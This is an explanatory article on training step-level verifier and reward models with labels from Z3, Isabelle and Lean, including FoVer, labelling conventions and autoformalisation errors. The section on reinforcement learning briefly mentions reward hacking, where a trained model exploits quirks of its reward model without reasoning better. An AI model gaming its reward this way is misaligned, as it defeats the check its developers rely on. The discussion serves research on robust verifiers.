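# Training Reward and Verifier Models on Labels from Formal and Symbolic Checkers

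## What is a verifier model, and where do its training labels come from?

A verifier model is a language model trained to judge whether a piece of reasoning is correct. It reads a problem and a proposed solution, usually written by another language model, and returns a verdict or a score. Training it requires many examples labeled with the correct verdict, and getting these examples is the main difficulty in building a verifier. People supplied the labels at first, and later other language models did. Newer work gets them from programs that determine correctness by fixed rules, such as logic solvers, proof assistants and simulators. Most of this research is concerned with whether a model trained this way also judges reasoning written in ordinary prose well.

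*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) set out the basic scheme. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers to judge finished solutions, generated many candidate solutions to each problem, and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. They tested this on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems, on which even the largest models of the time did badly. With more training data, this method improved faster than training a model on good solutions.

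Researchers call a verifier model a reward model when they use its score to select another model's outputs or to train that model. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and trains the model to produce higher-scoring ones. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. A PRM's training data therefore need a step label, either "correct" or "incorrect", on every step.

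A small problem shows the difference. A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, loses 6, and shares the rest equally between 2 classes. Each class then gives away 7 pencils and has 20 left. Here are three solutions, each with four steps, and their labels.

| | Sound solution | One slip | Two slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5 × 12 = 60: correct | 5 × 12 = 60: correct | 5 × 12 = 60: correct |
| Step 2 | 60 − 6 = 54: correct | 60 − 6 = 56: incorrect | 60 − 6 = 56: incorrect |
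| Step 3 | 54 ÷ 2 = 27: correct | 56 ÷ 2 = 28: incorrect | 56 ÷ 2 = 28: incorrect |
| Step 4 | 27 − 7 = 20: correct | 28 − 7 = 21: incorrect | 28 − 7 = 20: incorrect |
| Outcome label | correct | incorrect | correct |

For the solution with one slip, the outcome label shows that the answer is wrong but not where the slip occurred. The solution with two slips reaches the correct answer because the second slip undoes the first. Outcome labels usually come from automatically comparing the final answer with the known one, so this solution is labeled correct, and training on it teaches an ORM to approve bad arithmetic. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that their own ORM labels contain errors of this kind.

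The table marks step 3 of the faulty solutions as incorrect, even though 56 ÷ 2 is 28, because it follows the first-error convention, under which every step from the first faulty one onwards counts as incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) singles out the first error because what it means for a step to be correct may become ambiguous after it. Papers differ in how they label the later steps. Lightman and colleagues collect no labels beyond the first mistake, whereas *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which takes its labels from the proof assistant Lean, marks every later step incorrect.

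In the simplest kind of PRM, the model gives step *i* a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Write *y*ᵢ = 1 if the label is "correct" and *y*ᵢ = 0 if it is "incorrect". Training then pushes up the sum

Σᵢ [ *y*ᵢ log *r*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *r*ᵢ) ],

which is largest when the model gives 1 to every step with the label "correct" and 0 to every other. An ORM uses the same expression with a single term for the whole solution. Some newer verifiers write out their own reasoning before they commit to a label, and the LeanPRM verifier is one of them.

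Step labels take more work to collect than outcome labels, but they can produce a better reward model. Lightman and colleagues used each kind of reward model to select one of 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams. Selection by the PRM was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two models had different training sets, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment that varied only the type of label. An earlier comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), reaches a narrower conclusion. Outcome labels suffice, with less labeling work, if only the final answer matters, while step labels, or an approximation of them, help when the reasoning itself has to be right. The second case includes mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to check.

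### What the scores are for

The commonest use is best-of-K: draw K solutions to the same problem and keep the one that the verifier scores highest. A PRM returns several numbers per solution, so someone has to decide how to combine them, and a frequent choice is the minimum:

score(*s*) = minᵢ *r*ᵢ.

Suppose a PRM gives the steps of one solution 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94, and those of another 0.99, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.95. If each solution is scored by its lowest step, the first gets 0.94 and the second 0.20. Averaging would give the second 0.76, even though one wrong step invalidates the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores instead, which puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage. The choice between product and minimum made little difference in their test with 1,860 solutions per problem, where the product led to a correct answer on 78.2% of problems and the minimum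 on 77.6%.

A PRM can also guide a solution while it is being written. In beam search, a program keeps a few partial solutions, extends each in several ways, and keeps only the extensions that the PRM scores highest. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a typical set-up with four partial solutions and up to twelve continuations of each, so at every step the PRM scores up to 48 candidates and the program keeps the best four.

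In reinforcement learning, the verifier's score becomes part of the training signal. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) rewarded the language model Mistral-7B at the end of each step, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. A single reward from an ORM at the end of the solution raised it to 81.8%. Reinforcement learning is also the use that demands the most of a verifier. Gadetsky and colleagues describe the danger of reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit quirks of the reward model without reasoning any better.

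### Four sources of step labels

Training labels can come from people. Lightman and colleagues asked annotators to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. For most of the project, annotators stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one approach. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels, and later studies use it as the standard of comparison. Human labelling is expensive, especially for harder mathematics, because fewer people can judge it.

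**Monte Carlo roll-outs.** Wang and colleagues replaced the annotator with a count. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it, let a language model finish the problem several times from that point, and checked how many of the continuations reached the known answer. If *n* continuations end in the answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and the true answer is *a*\*, the estimate for the step is

*q* = (number of continuations with *a*ⱼ = *a*\*) / *n*.

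Wang and colleagues used *n* = 8. If seven of eight continuations from step 1 of the pencil problem reach 20, then *q* = 7/8 = 0.875. From the faulty step 2, which leaves 56 pencils, seven continuations might carry the mistake through to 21 while one corrects it and reaches 20, so *q* = 1/8 = 0.125. A developer can use *q* as a "soft" label or convert it to a "hard" label of 0 or 1. The hard rule in *Math-Shepherd* counts a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds, so the faulty subtraction gets the label "correct".

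Roll-out labels have another problem besides the choice of threshold. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that a roll-out estimates the chance of future success, whereas a step label should record whether the current step is correct. These differ when the model writing the continuations recovers from a wrong step or makes a mistake after a correct one. Roll-outs also take a lot of compute, with eight continuations for every step, and they need a known final answer, so they can't be used for proofs.

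**A stronger model's judgement.** Zhang and colleagues also asked a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whether each step was correct, which requires no known answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) aggregates many such verdicts on the same solution, again without human labels or reference answers. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, object that labels from a stronger model only distil what that model can already do. The objection has some force, but less when the aim is just a cheaper copy of a good judge. The methods can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the roll-outs and the larger model agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of their data.

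A checker is a program that decides correctness by fixed rules, so its verdict doesn't depend on an annotator's opinion or a language model's habits. Kamoi and colleagues built their method, FoVer, on two checkers, Z3 and Isabelle. A checker works only on the kind of problem it was designed for, and the problem must be written in a notation it can parse.

### What each kind of checker decides

An SMT solver, such as Z3, decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. It can therefore check an argument by testing whether the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. For example, to check that a whole number greater than 3 and less than 5 must be 4, we give the solver the premises and the denial of the conclusion: *x* is a whole number, *x* > 3, *x* < 5, and *x* ≠ 4. No value of *x* satisfies all four, so the conclusion follows. Any value that did would be a counterexample.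 The method covers only the parts of logic and arithmetic that have a mechanical decision procedure, which excludes a good deal of mathematics.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks whether a particular formal proof establishes a particular formal statement. It accepts the proof only if every step follows by its rules. A rejection does not show that the statement is false, since a true theorem can have a bad proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that a formal step can fail to compile, meaning that it does not pass Lean's check, even when the mathematics behind it is right.

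Given a situation and an action, a simulator computes the next situation from rules its programmers wrote. A chess program, for example, checks whether a move is legal and computes the resulting board. The label comes from comparing the simulator's output with what the reasoning predicted or proposed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) groups game outcomes and observable changes of state with program runs and formal acceptance, as rewards based on consequences in an environment. A simulator's result normally applies only to the case it ran, and its accuracy depends on the simulator's rules.

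### Soundness and completeness

These judges can be compared using two terms from logic. A judge is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. Neither property alone makes a judge useful, since a judge that rejects every solution is sound and one that accepts every solution is complete. Marking a faulty step correct (a missed error) is a failure of soundness, and marking a correct step incorrect (a false alarm) is a failure of completeness.

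In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) argue that accepting a wrong step does more harm than rejecting a correct one, because the system then builds on the wrong step, while a rejection often requires only another attempt. In training data, however, both kinds of error do damage, since missed errors train the verifier to accept mistakes and false alarms train it to reject good reasoning.

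A proof assistant aims at soundness by design, with respect to the formal text in front of it. A trained verifier has no such guarantee, and there is a theoretical reason to expect none. An earlier paper by the same group, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, considers a finite family of |*H*| candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. A candidate that errs on at least a fraction ε of solutions will agree with *m* random labelled examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*. Adding up over the family, one finds that

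*m* = (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to rule out every such candidate with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 170 labelled solutions. To learn a verifier that *never* accepts a faulty solution and still accepts most correct ones, the number of examples can have to grow in proportion to |*H*| itself, which here means something on the order of a million.

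Real language models are not simple finite families, so the figures are only illustrative. The guarantee also covers only solutions from the same source as the training examples. If a model keeps revising a rejected solution until the verifier accepts it, the final version may be unlike anything in the training data, and the guarantee no longer applies. Beam search and reinforcement learning both push solutions toward verifier acceptance in roughly the same way.

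### The checker works offline

The immediate reason to train a fallible model when a sound checker exists is that most reasoning is in ordinary prose, and a checker such as Lean accepts only formal proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that translating prose into Lean takes expert effort. Some systems still do it for every solution they score. One called Safe, which the paper cites, checks each step of a solution in Lean when scoring it.

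To build a checker-labelled verifier, developers run the checker once, offline, while assembling the training data. They store its verdicts as step labels and train a model on them. The trained model works without a solver or proof assistant and judges text that the checker could not have read. Its verdicts are estimates and do not inherit the checker's soundness.

Both central studies have to move from formal to ordinary language, but they do so at different stages. Kamoi and colleagues train the model on formal logic and formal proofs, with labels from Z3 and Isabelle, and then apply it to prose, relying on the model to generalise. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues make the move earlier, in the training data. They have a language model write each sentence of a proof next to a matching step in Lean, label the sentence according to Lean's check of that step, and show the verifier only the sentences.

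## How do a solver and a proof assistant label a single reasoning step?

The SMT solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle normally check a whole argument, and Isabelle stops at the first error. *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026) introduced FoVer, a method that makes both programs label one step at a time.

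The procedure is the same for the solver and the proof assistant. A language model writes a solution in a notation that the checker can parse, a filter removes malformed solutions, and the checker labels every step of the rest. The solutions come from two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which make many mistakes on their own, and no others are added.

### Logic steps and Z3

The logic problems come from FLDx2, a public collection of multi-step deduction exercises. Each exercise gives facts, written as formulas with arbitrary letters, and a hypothesis that the model must prove, disprove or declare unknown. After seeing six worked examples, the model writes a solution step by step, listing the facts used in each step and the conclusion drawn from them. It can also cite an earlier conclusion by a name such as "int1".

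Z3 can't test a line that refers to "int1" without knowing what "int1" stands for, so a small program first replaces the names with the formulas themselves. In one example from the paper, a step combines int2 and int1 into a new conclusion. After the replacement it reads

(¬C(b) ∧ D(b)) → (D(b) ∧ ¬C(b)),

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and C(b) means that the object b has the property C. The step now stands alone, and Z3 can judge it without the rest of the solution.

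As in the whole-number example earlier, Z3 tests the premises together with the denial of the conclusion. A step from premises *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ to a conclusion *Q* is valid exactly when

*P*₁ ∧ … ∧ *P*ₙ ∧ ¬*Q*

is unsatisfiable, which means that no assignment of true and false to the letters makes the whole formula true. Kamoi and colleagues illustrate this with two short steps:

1. ((A → B) ∧ A) → B
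2. (B ∧ (C → B)) → C

For step 1, Z3 receives A → B, A and ¬B. The last two require A to be true and B to be false, which makes A → B false. No assignment satisfies all three, so the step gets the label "correct". For step 2, Z3 receives B, C → B and ¬C. Making B true and C false satisfies all three, because an "if … then" statement counts as true when its first part is false. So the step gets the label "incorrect". This step has the same form as arguing that it must have rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet.

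A record from the released dataset shows how literally this test works. The hypothesis is ¬B, and the model's second step derives ¬B from fact 6. But fact 6 is ¬BA, where "BA" is a single symbol with no connection to B, so the label is "incorrect". ¬B is true in this exercise because fact 14 is ¬A ∧ ¬B, so the model reached a true conclusion from the wrong premise. A comparison with the right answer would not have revealed the mistake, and a hurried annotator might have missed it too.

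Kamoi and colleagues left out exercises whose solutions involve temporary assumptions, such as proofs by contradiction, because checking steps separately can miss an assumption that the solution never discharges.

### Proof steps and Isabelle

The second half of the method starts from GSM8K-level word problems, taken from GSM8K itself and from two larger collections, MetaMathQA and Big-Math. Qwen 2.5 7B rewrites each problem as a formal theorem, with one assumption for each quantity and an equation to prove. The model then writes a proof as a series of intermediate statements, each with a short justification. The justification is typically an instruction for Isabelle to derive the statement from the assumptions by simplification.

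In the first version of FoVer, the small models solved the problems in prose and a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, translated their solutions into Isabelle's notation. The revised version has no translator. This makes it easier to tell which model made the mistakes in the dataset, because a translator can correct errors or introduce new ones.

To check a single step, Kamoi and colleagues use Isabelle's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. Isabelle accepts any well-formed statement with "sorry" under it, true or false. They first put "sorry" under every step, so any error Isabelle still reports concerns the notation, not the reasoning. One proof in the paper fails this check because the model wrote "×" for multiplication, which Isabelle does not accept. Discarding such proofs keeps notation errors from being labeled as reasoning errors in the training data.

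For the labels, they put "sorry" under every step but one and run Isabelle again. Their example concerns Betty, who is saving for a wallet that costs $100. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. In outline, the proof states that:

1. Betty's savings are half the price of the wallet.
2. Her savings are 50.
3. The grandparents' gift is twice the parents' gift.
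4. The grandparents' gift is 30.
5. The two gifts together are 45.
6. The total is 95.
7. The amount still needed is the price minus the total.
8. The amount still needed is 5.

To test step 3, Isabelle assumes the other seven statements are true and checks only the justification of this one. Step 3 is labeled "correct" if Isabelle accepts the proof and "incorrect" if it reports an error. Each step has its own run, so an eight-step proof needs eight runs, plus the one that checks the notation.

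These runs take little compute. A single Z3 process checks all the logic data in less than ten minutes, and Isabelle needs about three seconds per step. The first version of the dataset had roughly 70,000 steps per 10,000 proofs. At three seconds each, Kamoi and colleagues' 40 parallel Isabelle processes would label 70,000 steps in about an hour and a half on ordinary processors. Unlike roll-outs, the labelling needs no language model.

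Isabelle checks each step against the formal problem, which may be a poor translation of the original. In one record, translated from a question about the ages of Jorge and Simon, an assumption computes Simon's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to his current age of 57. That makes him more than 2,000 years old, yet the theorem to prove is that he was 50. No sound proof can exist, but the individual steps still get sensible labels. The step that substitutes 57 into the sum passes, and the next step, which replaces the bracketed expression with 83, fails.

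Kamoi and colleagues argued in the first version that imperfect translations leave the labels accurate, because the dataset contains only the formal problem and the formal proof, which are what Isabelle checked. They are right about the labels, but only the trained verifier's performance can show whether mistranslated theorems, such as those about 2,000-year-old men, make good training material.

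### The dataset and the training objective

The resulting dataset, FoVer-40K, contains 40,000 labelled steps for training, deliberately balanced so that half are errors. In the first version's raw data, 41% to 44% of the logic steps were wrong, but only 13% to 14% of the proof steps were, so a verifier that always answered "correct" would have been right on about 86% of the proof steps.

Each training example is formatted as a conversation that opens with the problem and an instruction to evaluate every step of the solution. The steps follow one at a time, each with the reply "correct" or "incorrect". Only the last reply counts towards the training objective, and the earlier steps and replies serve as context. Kamoi and colleagues balanced the two labels across the last steps of the examples.

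The objective is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for language models, applied to that one word. If the problem is *q*, the steps are *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ and the right label for the last step is ℓ, training reduces

*L* = −log *p*(ℓ | *q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ, earlier labels),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the word ℓ. A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. At a probability of 0.2 the loss is about 1.61, and training pushes the model much harder. Kamoi and colleagues went through the data once in batches of 32, which makes about 1,250 updates, and trained each model in roughly an hour on four A100 GPUs.

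The verifier that comes out of this writes no explanation. To score step *i*, one reads off the model's raw scores for the two words, *a*ᵢ for "correct" and *b*ᵢ for "incorrect", and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

*r*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ) / (exp(*a*ᵢ) + exp(*b*ᵢ)).

For example, with *a*ᵢ = 2 and *b*ᵢ = −1, *r*ᵢ is about 0.95. To score a new solution, Kamoi and colleagues write "correct" after every step as a dummy reply, so the verifier can score the whole solution in a single pass. The verifier therefore scores each step in a context that marks all earlier steps as correct, which is close to the assumption under which Isabelle produced the labels.

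### What "correct" means after a mistake

FoVer checks each step independently, testing whether it follows assuming the earlier steps hold. In an example from the paper's first version, a model's solution to a logic exercise derives D(b), then ¬C(b), and then joins the two into D(b) ∧ ¬C(b). Z3 rejects the first two steps but accepts the third, because joining two statements with "and" is valid regardless of how they were derived. Under the first-error convention, all three steps would be labeled "incorrect".

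The difference is easy to write down. Let *v*ᵢ = 1 if step *i* follows from the statements it uses, taken as true, and *v*ᵢ = 0 if it does not. Then

- the step-independent label is *v*ᵢ;
- the first-error label is *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ᵢ, which drops to 0 at the first faulty step and stays there.

One can therefore compute first-error labels from step-independent labels, but not the reverse, because first-error labels do not record which steps after the first error were sound.

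Researchers have also tried other rules. The table applies four of them to a pencil-problem solution that contains one mistake and later corrects it.

| Step | Step-independent | First-error | Cut off after the first error | Credit for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 5 × 12 = 60 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. 60 − 6 = 56 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 3. 56 ÷ 2 = 28 | correct | incorrect | removed | incorrect |
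| 4. Step 2 was wrong: 60 − 6 = 54 | correct | incorrect | removed | correct |
| 5. 54 ÷ 2 = 27 | correct | incorrect | removed | correct |
| 6. 27 − 7 = 20 | correct | incorrect | removed | correct |

The first-error convention goes back to human annotation. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, annotators compared each model solution with a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. Under the convention, that single judgement supplied labels for the whole solution, and the researchers obtained 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Major mistakes included false statements and any step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. This definition is broader than a checker's, so annotators could count a true statement that leads to a dead end as a mistake, while Z3 or Isabelle would pass it.

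A more principled defence of the convention is that the label applies to the whole solution so far. *The Weakest Link Tells It All (2026)* labels prefixes, each consisting of the problem and all steps up to a given point, which avoids the ambiguity about single steps after an error. Adding steps to a prefix doesn't remove an error it already contains, so the label can never change back to correct. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, justify the same rule by how language models write. Lean can report that a tactic (a single proof command) is sound even when an earlier one failed, but Kim and Yun treat every tactic after the first failure as an error because the model wrote it as the continuation of an invalid proof.

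*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) deletes every step after the first incorrect one, which avoids having to label them. This leaves no doubtful labels, but also discards sound steps and later mistakes that a verifier could have learned from.

The first-error convention suits a finished proof better than reasoning in which the writer changes course. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) studies long solutions in which a model goes back over its own work, and the last column of the table follows its labelling rules. A step that builds on a mistake is incorrect, while one that repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct. Under the first-error convention, the repair in step 4 gets the same label as the mistake it repairs. Training on such labels therefore doesn't teach a verifier to score a model that corrects its errors above one that continues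 without correcting them.

Some steps after an error don't depend on it. Suppose Betty's proof gave her savings as 40 in step 2. The grandparents' gift in steps 3 and 4 doesn't depend on her savings, but the total in step 6 does. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls a mistake within a step a native error, and a valid step with a faulty premise an accumulation error. Under this scheme, step 2 is a native error, a total of 85 in step 6 would be an accumulation error, and steps 3 and 4 are correct. The first-error convention labels every step from step 2 onwards "incorrect". The distinction requires a record of which earlier steps each step uses. FoVer's logic solutions already contain this record, since every step lists its premises.

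If verifiers were perfect, the two main conventions would be equivalent for choosing among finished solutions, because under either one the lowest step label is 0 if a solution contains a faulty step and 1 otherwise. They can give different results in a search that ranks unfinished solutions by their newest step alone. A perfect step-independent verifier would give 56 ÷ 2 = 28 a score of 1 even if an earlier step was wrong, so the search would keep the faulty solution. To avoid this, the search would also have to use the scores of earlier steps.

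The choice also affects how one can test a verifier. The benchmark PRMBench marks only the erroneous steps as incorrect, whereas the verifier built by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues follows the first-error convention. PRMBench's standard score would have penalised every model for following their labelling instructions, so instead of using it they counted how often a verifier found the first error.

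### An earlier verifier trained on Lean's feedback

A year before FoVer, *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) had already trained a verifier on step labels from a proof assistant. Its aim, unlike FoVer's, was a better model for autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language.

Lu and colleagues built their training data from 14,250 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, using a language model to translate the theorems and their proofs into English. They trained a second model, built on Mistral 7B, to translate the English back into Lean, and Lean's compiler checked the output. They included the proofs because a mistranslated statement can still be valid Lean, and the mistake may appear only when a proof step fails.

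They built step labels from the compiler's messages using the first-error convention, which they credit to the 2022 work on word problems. They trained a "process-supervised verifier" on these labels, using the same kind of cross-entropy loss as FoVer and two special tokens for the verdicts. For comparison, they trained an outcome-supervised verifier with the same loss, but gave every step of an output the same label, based on whether the whole output compiled.

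Lu and colleagues found that verifiers trained on step labels were slightly better than those trained on outcome labels at picking an output that compiles from several candidates. On theorems drawn at random from Mathlib, the score was 30.3 with step labels and 27.3 with outcome labels. The advantage was about two points on two other test sets, one of basic theorems and one of ordinary mathematics questions. After further training on better data, the verifier with step labels was still about two points ahead on all three sets.

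Lu and colleagues also used the verifier to choose training examples for the translator. Before this, 21.9% of the translator's outputs on the random theorems compiled. Further training on outputs that compiled raised the figure to 26.2%, and training on outputs the verifier selected raised it to 25.9%, so the verifier was nearly as useful a filter as the compiler it had learned from. Using both filters gave 27.4%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the verifier adds something because its input includes the English as well as the Lean, so it may detect when the two disagree. That is plausible, but the compile rate doesn't measure whether the Lean matches the English. Human experts scored the improved model's translations 0.80 and the original's 0.78, a difference that was not statistically significant.

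In 2024, Lu and colleagues took step labels from Lean and trained a model to predict them. That model is effectively a PRM, although they did not call it one. Their work contradicts two claims by Kamoi and colleagues, who describe FoVer as the first attempt to use the verdicts of tools such as Isabelle, Coq and Lean as training signals for reward models. In the first version of the paper, they also claimed to be the first to use these tools for step labels in PRM training. The revised paper does not cite the 2024 work.

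Other precedents are looser. OpenAI's theorem prover GPT-f, described in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), included a value function that its developers trained repeatedly alongside a formal system. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) uses a critic model to grade the intermediate states of a Lean proof. Both guide a prover's search rather than judge whether a step is right. The PRM in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) is closer to FoVer and appeared in the same month. Its labels follow the first-error convention and come from a parser, a rule-based checker that finds the first mistake in a solution to an artificial arithmetic problem but is hardly a formal verification tool.

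A narrower claim to priority is easier to defend, because none of these earlier systems took step labels from a logic solver or used "sorry" to get a separate verdict on every step of a proof. Lu and colleagues also trained their verifier with the Lean compiler and used it to judge Lean output. Kamoi and colleagues tested theirs on ordinary prose, including kinds of problem that neither Z3 nor Isabelle had labelled, and reported gains on many of them.

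## How can a formal checker label proofs written in ordinary language?

To label an ordinary proof with Lean, researchers have to link its sentences to Lean code, and they have done this in two ways. Some translate finished text into Lean. This works on any text, including existing proofs, but if the translation is wrong, the label applies to a different statement from the one in the text. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead have a model write the prose and the Lean code together, which limits them to proofs that the model writes for this purpose.

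### Translating finished solutions

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, translate a solution one step at a time. GPT-4o reads the problem, the earlier steps and the step to be checked, and writes a Lean theorem that would establish the step if proved. In one of their examples, a shirt's sale price of $14.40 is 60% off the original price, and the solution says that the original price was $36. The Lean theorem has two premises,

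sale price = 14.40 and sale price = 0.4 × original price,

and the conclusion that the original price is 36. Another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks them.

The translator turned "60% off" into the factor 0.4. Suppose a solution misread the phrase as "60% of" and arrived at $24. If the translator still writes 0.4, the theorem is false and Lean will reject any proof of it. If the translator follows the solution and writes 0.6, the theorem is true and Lean accepts its proof despite the misreading.

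Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, the translation failed, the prover found a proof, or the prover found none. The last state is hard to interpret because the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have run out of attempts. Liu and colleagues ran the procedure on Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements (about 71%, although the paper gives 72.2%), and the prover proved 25,017 of these. Solutions with the right final answer accounted for 56.7% of the proved steps and 40.4% of the unproved ones.

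That gap is much too small to justify labelling every unproved step "incorrect". Liu and colleagues instead train a very small neural network to predict from the sequence of states whether the final answer is right, and combine its score with that of an existing PRM. When they used the combined score to choose among five Llama 3.1 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the choice was correct 60.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the PRM alone and 55.1% for the small network alone. The Lean evidence therefore makes the scoring of whole solutions somewhat more accurate, but this method is too noisy to supply step labels for training.

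### When the translation says something else

Lu and colleagues recognised that a mistranslated statement can still compile. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of translating "There are infinitely many odd numbers" into a Lean statement that there are infinitely many primes. The Lean statement compiles and is even provable.

Most mistranslations are less obvious. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (here, a closed and bounded set of real numbers) attains its maximum. In a faithful version, some *x* in the set satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in the set. If the translator swaps the order, so that for every *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), the statement becomes trivial, because *x* can be *y* itself. Another version leaves out the condition that the set is not empty, which makes it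 false.

These two slips would cause opposite labelling errors. The missing condition causes a false alarm because it makes a sound claim unprovable. The swapped order causes missed errors because it makes the statement provable for any set, including open intervals, on which a continuous function need not have a maximum. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of an autoformaliser's outputs changed the meaning in some way.

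The size of the problem depends heavily on the translator. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks, accepting a translation only if it compiled and two language models judged it faithful. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could revise its output using Lean's feedback, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% both compiled and were judged faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference, 23.8 of 29.5 percentage points, was due to translation errors. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiling, but nearly half of that gain came from translations judged unfaithful.

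Newer models do much better. With a single attempt and GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of the statements accepted, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. A closer review of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations classified only four as translation errors. Figures from 2025 therefore understate how well models now translate, at least for textbook statements. Labelling is harder because the translator has to preserve the mistakes in a faulty step, and a capable model may correct them.

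### Checking the translation before the proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of meaning between the translation and the proof. The system samples several answers to a problem and passes the most common one, along with the question, through three models.

| Part | Task | Reported accuracy on 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autoformaliser (Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B) | Writes up to eight Lean statements of the question and answer | Valid Lean for 477 problems (95.4%) |
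| Consistency checker (QwQ-32B) | Compares the statements with the original and selects one | Right in 85.3% of cases |
| Prover (Goedel-Prover-V2-32B) | Makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, which Lean checks | 87.6% for the verifier in this configuration |

The autoformaliser produced valid Lean for 97.1% of miniF2F, a standard set of formalised competition problems, but for only 66.7% of the problems from AIME 2025, a hard American school competition. The consistency checker was right 80.4% and 84.4% of the time on two external benchmarks.

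On the training problems, the whole pipeline had a precision of 84.5% (the share of accepted answers that were right) and a recall of 88.0% (the share of right answers that it accepted). A language model judging the same kind of question without Lean had a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 96.1%, so the pipeline accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. Nearly one in six of the answers the pipeline accepted was wrong, even though Lean had accepted a proof for each.

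Chen and colleagues trace these errors to translation and consistency checking, not to the prover. They also call translation failures conservative, because a problem without a valid Lean statement never earns a positive reward. That reasoning doesn't cover valid statements with the wrong meaning, which are more dangerous because they can earn a reward if the consistency checker misses the mistake.

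The pipeline judges only the final answer. Checking the steps of a proof raises another problem, which *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a locality mismatch. If a proof derives *b* from *a* and then *c* from *b*, a strong prover may go straight from *a* to *c*. This shows that *c* follows from *a*, but either written step may still be wrong.

They therefore have a language model break a proof into small transitions, translate the suspicious ones into Lean, and score each translation for faithfulness:

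*S* = √(*S*_prem × *S*_conc) × *S*_hol.

Lean's result counts as strong evidence only if the translation is faithful. *S*_prem and *S*_conc measure how well the Lean statement preserves the premises and the conclusion, respectively. *S*_hol is an overall score that falls for errors such as a reversed implication. If a translation preserves the conclusion perfectly but omits half of the premises, and its overall score is 0.9, it gets √(0.5 × 1) × 0.9, or about 0.64.

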